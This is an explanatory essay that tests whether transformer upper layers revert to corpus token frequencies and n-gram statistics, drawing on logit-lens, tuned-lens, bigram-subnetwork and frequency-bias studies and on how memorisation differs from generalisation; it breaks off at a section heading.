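# Do a transformer's upper layers fall back on corpus statistics? Testing the claim and separating memorisation from generalisation

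## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. It does this with a stack of layers, each of which adds something to what the layers below have computed. Researchers have asked for years what the different layers contribute. One answer, worded in several ways, is that the upper layers (roughly the last third) increasingly reflect surface statistics of the training text, such as which words are common and which tend to occur together. On this view, the middle layers represent the input more fully, and some of the information needed for a decision is lost before the output.

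That statement combines at least four claims, and tracing a prediction through the layers shows that some can be true while others are false.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Consider the illustrative prompt "The capital of Australia is". A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). An embedding matrix (a lookup table with one row per token in the vocabulary) turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The hidden state at that token's position starts from this vector. The last token is "is", and its starting vector contains nothing about Australia.

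Each layer then makes two additions to the vector, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. The first comes from the attention block, which consists of several heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the (linearly transformed) vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the current vector. The weights depend on how well a learned projection of the current vector matches a learned projection of the vector at each of those positions. Information moves between positions only through attention, which is how anything about "capital" or "Australia" reaches the position of "is".

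The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by another learned matrix and adds the result back. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this block as a kind of memory: one matrix detects patterns in the vector, and the other supplies something to add for each pattern detected. With h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ, a whole layer comes to

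h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information added by a layer stays in the sum unless a later layer actively cancels it. So if task information disappears near the top, later layers must have erased it or added so much else that it became hard to recover. They saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do erase information.

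After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the sum to give a vector h. The unembedding matrix contains a vector w(v) for each token v in the vocabulary, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product h · w(v). A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. "Canberra" is more probable than "Sydney" when h · (w(Canberra) − w(Sydney)) is positive, so the comparison depends only on the component of h along one direction, in a space that may have thousands of dimensions.

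Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight into the unembedding. Its only input is the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, the counts of which token follows which ("Barack", then "Obama"). Every transformer contains the same direct path, so simple corpus statistics are available before the first layer. For the upper layers to *fall back* on them, the layers in between must first have moved the prediction away from those statistics, and the upper layers must then move it part of the way back.

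### What training rewards

Training adjusts all these matrices so that the model gives high probability to the text in the corpus. At each position the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes the target of training as the conditional distribution of the token given its context. For the Australian prompt, this distribution is the share of each continuation in text of this kind, and it would include "Canberra" but also "a", "not" and "often".

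The penalty doesn't depend on truth or on how the model arrives at its probability. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trace the problem they study to this objective, which encourages a model to use any statistical patterns that help predict the next word, including easily learned co-occurrences. This is a fair reason to suspect that transformers rely on word counts, but not that the *upper layers* in particular do. The objective scores the output, and a prediction that uses the whole context beats one that uses only frequencies wherever the context is informative. A final layer perfectly adapted to the objective would give the full conditional distribution, which for most prompts is far from raw counts.

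Even with perfect adaptation, the upper layers would hold different information from the lower ones. At each position the model receives one token and has to predict the next, so at some depth the hidden state must shift from representing the input token to representing the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) decoded each layer of a pretrained model into its nearest token. Layers 0 to 6 matched the input, layers 21 to 26 matched the next token, and the layers in between decoded to nothing meaningful. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had already found, in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, that in left-to-right language models information about the past fades toward the top while predictions about the future form. We would therefore expect a model that predicts well to lose information about the input in its upper layers, even if it doesn't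 fall back on word counts.

### Four statements

Separated out, the claim reads as follows.

1. Next-token predictions from upper layers lie closer to corpus statistics (token frequencies, n-gram counts) than predictions from middle layers.
2. The similarity structure of upper-layer hidden states, meaning which items lie near which, matches word co-occurrence better than that of middle layers.
3. Upper layers carry less task information than middle layers, task information being whatever in a hidden state helps to give the right answer on a stated task.
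4. Upper layers hold memorised training material.

Statements 1 to 3 are comparisons, so measuring only the final layer is not enough to test any of them. Statement 3 also needs a named task, because a layer that is poor for sorting documents by topic can be excellent for naming a capital. Statement 4 is about where the model stores information. Supporting it requires showing that disabling or altering the upper layers damages performance on memorised items more than on other items, and more than doing the same to lower layers does.

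Published versions of the claim cover less than this list. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, write that the very last layer can become "overly specialized to the pretraining objective", which is a version of statement 3 and does not mention co-occurrence or memorised text. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, do mention memorisation, writing that "the final layers tend to memorize training patterns". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which compares language models with brain activity, cites as background the similar claim that final layers become "overly tuned to pretraining". This does not imply that the upper layers fall back on statistics, because the pretraining objective rewards good use of context.

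*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that points the other way. It calls language models "early statistical guessers and late contextual integrators", which places the guesses of frequent tokens in the lower layers.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose that "Sydney" occurs near "Australia" in the training text more often than "Canberra" does, even though Canberra is the right answer. This is plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar case, in which models name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" and "Canada" so often occur together. The four statements can now be true or false independently of one another.

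Suppose the middle layers favour Canberra but the final layer ranks Sydney first. Statement 1 holds for this prompt, but statement 3 need not, because Canberra may have lost narrowly, with evidence for it still in the hidden state where a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) could find it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured a similar gap in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 factual questions per model, they checked whether the first token of the right answer was decodable between 40% and 90% of the depth, more strongly than up to eight wrong answers of the same type. They then checked whether the final readout ranked that token first. In a substantial fraction of the failures, the right token was decodable but the model ranked another token first. This establishes that a wrong output does not necessarily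 mean the information was never there, though it does not establish that the answer survives to the final layer, because the range they tested excludes the last tenth of the layers.

Statement 3 can also hold when statement 1 fails. Suppose the final layer gives Canberra a probability of 0.95. This is far from what the co-occurrence counts would predict, so statement 1 fails. But the state at that position may have lost all information that isn't needed to predict the next token, such as the tone of the passage or the fact that it came from a school quiz. Statement 3 then holds for any task that depends on that information.

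The geometry of the upper-layer states and the model's predictions can vary independently. Suppose we add the same vector c to the upper-layer state of every prompt. The difference between any two states is unchanged, and so are the distances between prompts, so by that measure statement 2 is no truer than before. But the logit of every token v shifts by c · w(v) (leaving aside the final normalisation), so if c points toward frequent tokens, every prediction moves toward them. Conversely, co-occurrence could describe the geometry well and the predictions badly. The states for "The capital of Australia is" and "The largest city in Australia is" could lie close together because the two prompts appear with similar words, while the small difference between them falls along the direction that separates Canberra from Sydney.

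Memorised text and corpus statistics can favour different answers. A model that has memorised the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" from one encyclopedia page is less likely to answer "Sydney" as a result. A model that answers "Sydney" because the word often appears near "Australia" has learned this from thousands of documents, and deleting any one of them would not change its answer. So evidence that upper layers favour common words is not evidence that they hold memorised text, and for a rare sentence it would be mild evidence that they don't.

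### Memorising, generalising, and doing both

In everyday use, memorising a text means being able to repeat it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reports that a prominent research definition is similar, counting a text as memorised if the model reproduces it verbatim. But verbatim output can have other causes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training item that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would produce the same digits without having seen them. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use the example of a murder "committed by John Doe", which a model may complete correctly only because John Doe is such a common placeholder. They checked whether a continuation was likely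 specifically after its own training prefix or also after many unrelated prefixes. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that older criteria would label memorised were consistent with simply being common, with the exact share depending on the threshold.

Memorisation is better defined as performance on an item that depends on that item, or a near copy, having been in the training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures this as models' expected performance on an example when trained with it, minus their expected performance when trained without it. Generalisation is correct performance on items that were not in the training data. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of information. They define memorisation as the information a model contains about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information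 it contains about the process that produced the data.

Under these definitions, a model can both memorise and generalise on the same item, so we can't always classify its answer as one or the other. For example, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 if a certain sentence was in its training data and 0.6 if it was not. The 0.6 comes from other text about subjects such as embassies and parliament, and the remaining 0.3 comes from having seen that sentence. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found something similar inside trained models. When a model had memorised noisy answers, the computations that lead to the correct answers persisted, and the model built on them to memorise the noisy ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, acknowledges that there is no clear line between memorisation and generalisation.

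A fact such as Australia's capital cannot be worked out from a rule, as a power of two can, so a model whose training data contains no trace of the fact cannot be expected to get it right. A model that has learned the fact can still generalise by *using* it to answer questions that the training data did not contain.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with made-up countries, cities and animals. They fine-tuned models either on plain statements ("The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", in ten phrasings) or on passages that conveyed the same fact indirectly, in which the right pair of names co-occurred no more often than the wrong pairs. LLaMA 3 8B answered simple questions with 100% accuracy after either kind of training. On questions that required chaining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the model trained on plain statements scored 38.8% and the model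 trained on indirect passages scored 92.5%.

A negation test showed the same weakness. Models fine-tuned on plain statements gave the city's name almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is", which is what co-occurrence alone would produce. These were new facts learned from a small corpus, and Zhang and colleagues allow that pretraining may succeed where fine-tuning fails because it supplies many variations of each common fact. But the experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on the simple question with very little usable knowledge.

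Real completions are just as hard to sort by looking at them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) divides them into exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. In one of its examples, a model confidently assigns Ukrainian citizenship to "Serok Nuvrome", a name with no page views, apparently because of how the name sounds. In a sample answer from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a small model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then describes it as the country's largest city, on the northern coast. A test that checked only the first word of the answer would have marked the model correct, even though Canberra is inland, in the south-east, and much smaller than Sydney.

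## Comparing each layer's predictions with token frequencies and n-grams

Statement 1 is that predictions from upper layers are closer to corpus statistics than predictions from middle layers are. A transformer makes its prediction only at the top, so to test this we need a way to read predictions from lower layers, a table of corpus counts to compare them with, and a measure of the distance between the two.

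### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The simplest method skips the layers that remain. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens. It takes the hidden state after layer ℓ and applies the two steps that normally follow the last layer, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix U:

logits(ℓ) = U · norm(h(ℓ))

A softmax then gives probabilities as usual. This can work because all layers add to the same running sum, so the middle layers can use the same coordinates as the last one, although they are not guaranteed to.

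In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lowest layers sometimes predicted nonsense (one top guess was "Garland"), and higher layers predicted increasingly sensible words. Individual prompts gave evidence both for and against the upper layers falling back on corpus statistics, so a real test has to average over many prompts. After "model with 175", where the next word was "billion", an earlier layer ranked "million" first, but the model's final prediction was a comma. As statement 1 describes, a reasonable guess gave way to one of the most common tokens in English. Another prompt contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, and this fairly rare word became the top guess only in the very last layers.

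The logit lens also fails on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes a correction. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A(ℓ) and a vector b(ℓ) that translate the hidden state before the logit lens reads it:

logits(ℓ) = U · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to match the final layer's prediction on the same text. The tuned lens therefore measures how well a linear translation of the hidden state can predict the model's output, which is slightly different from what the logit lens measures. Most of the disputes below come from this difference.

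### Scoring a prediction against the counts

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the prediction from corpus counts and p is the prediction from a layer, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · ln( q(v) / p(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two predictions are identical, and it grows when p gives little probability to tokens that are likely under q.

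As an example, take a vocabulary of four tokens ("the", "a", "Sydney", "Canberra") and the prompt "The capital of Australia is". Suppose a lens on a middle layer gives these tokens the logits 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.79. Exponentiating gives 1, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose also that the unigram frequencies, counted over the whole corpus, are 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. Then

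KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.2) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.6) ≈ 1.22

For the bigram baseline, we replace the overall frequencies with the frequencies of tokens that follow "is", say 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, and repeat the calculation. The table shows the results for an early layer, the middle layer and two imaginary final layers.

| Prediction from | the | a | Sydney | Canberra | KL, unigram | KL, bigram |
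|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Final layer that falls back | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Final layer that does not | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.88 | 1.86 |

Statement 1 predicts a curve that rises from the early layers to the middle ones and then comes down again.

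However, a curve can also fall for other reasons. A layer that gave all four tokens a probability of 0.25 would score 0.42 against the unigram counts, much closer than the middle layer's 1.22, although that prediction contains no information about frequency. A prediction that has only become less certain can therefore look like a return to word counts, so it helps to report how spread out each layer's prediction is as well. On some prompts, "the" is also the right next token, and a good prediction should then lie near the counts.

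The order of q and p also matters. With p first, the formula divides by the corpus probability, which is zero for any continuation that never occurs in the corpus, and one such token makes the result infinite. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) avoids this by using the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and always lies between 0 and 1. For the middle layer and the unigram counts above, it is 0.70.

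### Frequent tokens dominate the early layers

Gupta and colleagues come closest to this layer-by-layer test, although they counted frequent tokens instead of computing a divergence. They cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at a random word and used tuned lenses to read the top-ranked next token at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They sorted these tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about 23–25% of the text, the next 90 another 16–20%, and the next 900 another 16–21%. The remaining tens of thousands of tokens make up 35–40%.

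In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of top-ranked predictions at the first layer and about 33% at the output. The share from outside the most frequent thousand tokens started at about 10% and increased roughly fourfold by the final layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Even the final figure of 33% is higher than these ten tokens' share of the text, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the output relies too much on token frequency. When twenty different nouns could come next, "the" may rank first because it is more likely than any one of them, even if it is less likely than all of them combined.

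In Pythia-6.9B, almost 80% of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked token at around layer 5 of 32 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

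On this measure, statement 1 is backwards. Frequent tokens dominate the lowest layers' predictions, and rarer tokens that fit the context appear in the upper layers' predictions.

Factual answers followed the same pattern. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token typically emerged around layer 27, in the upper part of the model. But Gupta and colleagues included only correctly answered questions in this analysis, because it is hard to tell where a wrong answer ends. This excludes the cases most relevant here, in which the middle layers rank "Canberra" first but the final layer predicts "Sydney". An appendix does examine wrong answers, using another language model to mark where each one ends, but it tracks only how the wrong answer emerges across the layers, without following the right one.

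### Does the lens produce the frequent guesses?

The main objection to these results is that the corpus statistics may come from the tuned lens's training rather than from the model's layers. If a layer's hidden state contained nothing useful about the next token, the lens would minimise its training loss by outputting the average of all the model's final predictions, which is close to the unigram distribution. The top guess would then always be the most frequent token, and a plot of that layer would appear to show the model guessing from corpus statistics.

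The first layer must contain some information, because a lens with no information would predict a top-ten token 100% of the time instead of 75%. But it may contain very little. Gupta and colleagues offered several replies to this objection.

They compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token at early layers with the average at the final layer. The two matched closely, so they concluded that the lens does not place extra probability on frequent tokens. This check cannot settle the question, because a lens that ignored the hidden state and always gave the model's average prediction would pass it perfectly.

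They also argue that a training artefact would appear at every layer, since every lens minimises the same loss, but frequent tokens dominate only at early layers. However, the objection applies only to layers that contain little information about the next token, which are the early ones.

Their best evidence is a retrained lens. They reduced the contribution of the token "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token from the third frequency group. If the lens were simply reproducing averages, "the" should have almost vanished from the top guesses, but in Pythia-6.9B it remained the second most common top guess in early layers. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, but it tests only one token, with the other nine at full weight. A lens also can't adjust each token separately, because it works through the model's fixed unembedding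 matrix. If "the" and "a" have similar vectors there, a translation that raises one will tend to raise the other. A more direct control would be to train the same lens on hidden states shuffled between prompts and see how much of the pattern remained.

A trained linear map can sometimes produce a respectable prediction before the model has computed anything, which is a further reason for caution. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) fitted a linear map from a token's raw embedding, before any layer has acted on it, towards a bigram prediction. The map's output correlated with true bigram predictions at r = 0.936 in Pythia 1B and 0.921 in a retrained GPT-2 small, but only 0.615 in Pythia 160M. Chang and Bergen conclude that the logit lens is too weak for early layers and the tuned lens may be too strong.

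The two lenses also show different trends. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that most top guesses in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent tokens, and that frequent tokens received far less probability there than at the output. They attribute this to the lens failing on early layers, which is probably right, since others have often reported such failures. But someone using only the logit lens would see predictions move toward frequent tokens with depth, and could easily take this as evidence for statement 1.

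The tuned lens has the opposite weakness, which matters more for the upper layers. Suppose the layers above the middle add a constant vector c that pushes all predictions toward frequent tokens. The tuned lens at the middle layer could reproduce the final prediction exactly by setting b(ℓ) to c and leaving the hidden state otherwise unchanged, so it would already show the shift there. A plot would then show no shift toward frequent tokens in the upper layers, even though those layers caused it. The logit lens would show the shift in the layers where it happened.

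The last few layers' predictions should be compared with both token frequencies and n-grams. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa (a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text). It reports that in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the strength of known next words changes sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last. It did not compare the predictions with corpus frequencies, so we can't tell whether the change brings them closer to those frequencies. It does show that predictions can change a lot in the last layer, and that this depends on the model.

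### A bigram predictor near the bottom

In the main experiment in *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen tested whether some small part of a trained model, with everything else set to zero, would predict the next token from the current one alone. The experiment used no lens and covered Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and GPT-2 small, medium and large.

The method freezes the model and attaches one adjustable number to each parameter, except those in the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation steps. A sigmoid function turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the parameter. Training adjusts these values to bring the masked model's output close to the bigram distribution while keeping as few parameters as possible. The sigmoid gradually sharpens during training, so each value ends up near 0 (remove) or 1 (keep).

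They scored the masked model by correlating its surprisal on each token (−log p, the penalty used in training) with the surprisal computed from bigram counts. In every model they found a subnetwork with r above 0.95. The correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million active parameters, regardless of the full model's size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with only about 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached 0.959.

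The first layer's MLP held the largest share of these parameters at every stage of training examined. The subnetwork spread out somewhat later in training, and by the end 17.9% of its parameters in Pythia 1B were in attention blocks.

The first layer also makes the largest change in what the hidden state represents. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states to the input embeddings and to the final hidden states, and measured how much rotation each map required. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this change, and random subnetworks of the same size mostly did not. This agrees with *interpreting GPT*, which found that GPT-2's hidden states resemble the output more than the input after a single layer.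 The shift described in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* occurs much later, but that paper looked at the nearest token rather than the rotation of a fitted map.

A search over millions of masks can find structure that the model doesn't use, and some of the structure found here clearly came from the search. In a randomly initialised Pythia 1B, the same method found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.896, which rose to 0.986 with the trained embeddings put back in. Deleting the subnetwork from a trained model gives better evidence. This raised the loss about as much as deleting a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's full behaviour, and the model produced text that repeated a single frequent token. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. These parameters therefore matter, but perhaps because later layers depend on that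 first rotation and not because the model needs bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at an early layer.

They also measured how closely the complete models follow bigrams. The correlation was 0.737 for Pythia 70M, 0.690 for 160M, 0.650 for 410M and 0.632 for 1B. GPT-2 showed a smaller drop, from 0.624 in the small version to 0.583 in the large one. The layers after the first move the prediction well away from bigram statistics, and further in larger Pythia models. Any late return to bigrams would have to be partial.

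### Longer n-grams describe the output better

A model might stop relying on bigrams but still rely on longer n-grams. Nguyen tested this with a more flexible set of rules. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then looks up what followed all matching sequences in the training data. For "the tired dog", one rule would look for the whole phrase, another would drop "tired" and look for "the dog", and a third would look for "the" and "dog" with any token between them. There are 378 distinct rules.

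For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. With one token of context, the best rule and a 160-million-parameter model agreed on the top token 30% of the time on held-out text from TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. With seven tokens, they agreed 78% of the time, or 79% with a different distance measure. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

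These percentages are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, one will often fit. A single fixed procedure, which uses the longest recent sequence found in the training data, agreed with the TinyStories model only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen states that the rules describe predictions but do not explain them. Choosing a rule for a particular sentence also involves choosing which tokens matter, which is much of what we would credit to the model's use of context.

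During training, models' predictions eventually move away from short n-gram statistics. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured the KL divergence between models' outputs and corpus counts, and found that the outputs first approached unigram frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then moved away from both. In Nguyen's models, the distance to rules with up to four tokens of context fell and later rose, while the distance to rules with six or seven tokens kept falling.

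*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same sequence across 1,418 saved models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two types that are not transformers. The test words came from sentences that were absent from the training data. Correlations between the models' predictions and n-grams of one to five words peaked one after another, and larger models then moved further from the shorter n-grams. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. However, good predictions and n-gram counts would correlate strongly even if the model never computed an n-gram, because both track which words come next.

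Nguyen's overfitting experiment also bears on statement 4. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for ten passes over TinyStories began to memorise, with its loss falling on training text and rising on new text. When Nguyen gave the same model only the last few tokens of each passage, its loss eventually rose on both training and new text. As the model memorised long passages, it became worse at predicting from short contexts, and its output moved away from short n-gram statistics. This is hard to reconcile with any version of the claim that treats memorisation and reliance on n-gram statistics as a single tendency.

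All the studies of n-gram rules and training phases measured only the model's final output, so they don't show whether the sequence seen over training also appears across layers, with unigrams at the bottom, bigrams above them and context at the top. The early-layer results fit that pattern loosely.

### Counts from the corpus and counts from the prompt

"Unigram" and "bigram" can also refer to counts within the prompt itself. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes small transformers that rely on the prompt's unigram and bigram statistics when they face an unfamiliar task, which is close to the opposite of falling back on corpus statistics.

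In one of their experiments, each training sequence consists of rolls of a biased six-sided die, and different sequences use different dice. After training on enough dice, the model can predict rolls of a die it has never seen by using the frequencies of the faces so far. Suppose a new die has come up six in 14 of 20 rolls. The prompt's unigram frequency for six is 0.7, while the corpus unigram frequency, averaged over many randomly biased dice, is about 0.17. If a layer gives six a probability near 0.7, its prediction is close to the prompt's unigram distribution but far from the corpus's, because the model has used its context.

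*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies induction heads, which can do this kind of counting. These attention heads find earlier places in the prompt where the recent tokens also occurred, and raise the probability of whatever followed them. On artificial sequences with five possible tokens, two-layer transformers combined counts from shorter and longer contexts and came close to the best possible prediction. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, the training signal nearly vanishes at solutions based on shorter n-grams, which could explain why training slows down near them. This result also concerns counts taken from the prompt.

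Large models use both corpus statistics and statistics from the prompt. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) gave Pythia-12B text generated from the bigram frequencies of its own training corpus. From about step 8,000 of training, the model's loss fell as it read further into this text, so it was learning something from the prompt even where corpus bigrams were the correct answer. The "plasma" example from GPT-2 distinguishes the two sources more clearly. "Say plasma" is a rare bigram in English but had already occurred in the prompt, so when the last layers made "plasma" the top prediction, they moved toward the prompt's statistics and away from the corpus's. A researcher who compared the predictions with only one of the two sets of statistics could mistake this for a move toward the corpus's.

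No published study seems to plot the distance from n-gram predictions at every layer of a language model, with either baseline. The Pythia models and their training corpus could be used for this, since both are public and researchers have already counted the corpus's unigrams and bigrams. For now, the evidence against statement 1 is strongest for the broad trend from the early layers to the output and weakest for the last few layers, where a tuned lens could hide a constant shift toward frequent tokens and some neurons act on token frequency directly.

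## Checking how the final layers use token frequency

Some components near the output raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is in the training text. They are the best mechanistic evidence for statement 1, because researchers can switch them off and see whether the prediction moves toward or away from corpus frequencies. But a model that predicts well also uses token frequency, and we can calculate how much.

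### Adding token frequency to a prediction

Let f(v) be the unigram frequency of token v. Suppose a late component adds a multiple a of its logarithm to each token's logit:

new logit(v) = logit(v) + a · ln f(v)

After the softmax, this multiplies each probability by f(v)^a and rescales the results to sum to 1. A positive a shifts probability from rare tokens to frequent ones.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with "the" 16 times as frequent as "Canberra" and "Sydney" four times as frequent as "Canberra". With a = 0.5, the shift multiplies "the" by 4 and "Sydney" by 2 relative to "Canberra". The table applies this shift to made-up predictions for "The capital of Australia is". Each set of three numbers is in the order "the", "Sydney", "Canberra". The expected loss is the average training penalty, −ln p, over the tokens that actually follow.

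| Prediction | Before the shift | After the shift | What actually follows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, and rightly so | 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.76 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.39 → 0.46 |
| Overconfident | 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.76 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.60 | 1.29 → 1.00 |
| Uncertain | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.13 → 1.05 |

The shift changes the top answer only if it is larger than the leading token's margin. In the confident predictions, "Canberra" leads "the" by ln(0.90/0.04) ≈ 3.1 logits, and the shift gives "the" only ln 4 ≈ 1.4. In the uncertain prediction, the lead is about 0.3, so both "the" and "Sydney" overtake "Canberra".

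The loss follows a different rule. A small shift lowers it whenever the tokens that actually follow have a higher average log frequency (ln f) than the prediction implies. In the uncertain case, the shift therefore lowers the loss even though it replaces the right answer to the quiz question with "the".

Bayes' rule shows why a well-trained model might need such a term:

ln P(v | context) = ln f(v) + ln( P(context | v) / P(context) )

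The last term measures how strongly the context favours v. If the context contains no evidence, this term is zero and the best possible prediction is the unigram distribution. If the evidence is strong, this term outweighs the frequency term. Log frequency is part of the ideal prediction for every prompt, so finding it near the output does not show that the model has stopped using the context.

The shift also does not necessarily destroy task information. If a is known, subtracting a · ln f(v) recovers the original logits exactly. Even if a is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt, the shift does not change the odds between two equally frequent city names.

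### A fixed shift after the last layer

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a shift of this kind in the final normalisation step of BERT (a model that fills in blanks) and GPT-2. This step ends by adding a learned vector b, which is the same for every prompt. The unembedding turns b into a fixed addition to each logit, b · w(v). The rank correlation between these additions and word frequency was 0.78 in GPT-2 small and ranged from 0.43 to 0.70 in the larger versions.

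To see what the vector does, they removed it and averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 sequences of web text. Removing it made rare words more probable and common words less probable. In GPT-2 small, the KL divergence between the average prediction and the corpus frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. The effect was much smaller in larger models. From the same starting point, the divergence rose to 0.34 in GPT-2 medium and to 0.17 in the large and XL versions.

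We can conclude little from the low starting value, because a model's average prediction can match the unigram distribution even if every prediction is far from it. The experiment does show that GPT-2 small relies on b to get its overall word frequencies right.

The effect of removing b also depends on model size. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. Halving b in GPT-2 large made generated text slightly more varied, with almost no loss of quality on an automatic measure. But when the model could sample from its whole vocabulary instead of only the likelier words, the same change clearly reduced quality.

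Kobayashi and colleagues also checked whether BERT base's hidden states already pointed along b before the model added it. The average absolute cosine was 0.08, which they take as evidence that the frequency bias is absent until this step. That is nearly perpendicular, but two random directions in BERT base's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so some alignment may exist. Even a small cosine can give the hidden state a substantial component along b if the hidden state has a large norm.

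If most of the shift does come from b, it is weak evidence for a claim about upper layers, because b isn't part of any layer. The logit lens also includes the final normalisation, which adds b to every layer's prediction. Comparing a middle layer with the last one would therefore show no late move toward frequent tokens, even though the real model applies the shift only at the end.

### Neurons that vary the shift

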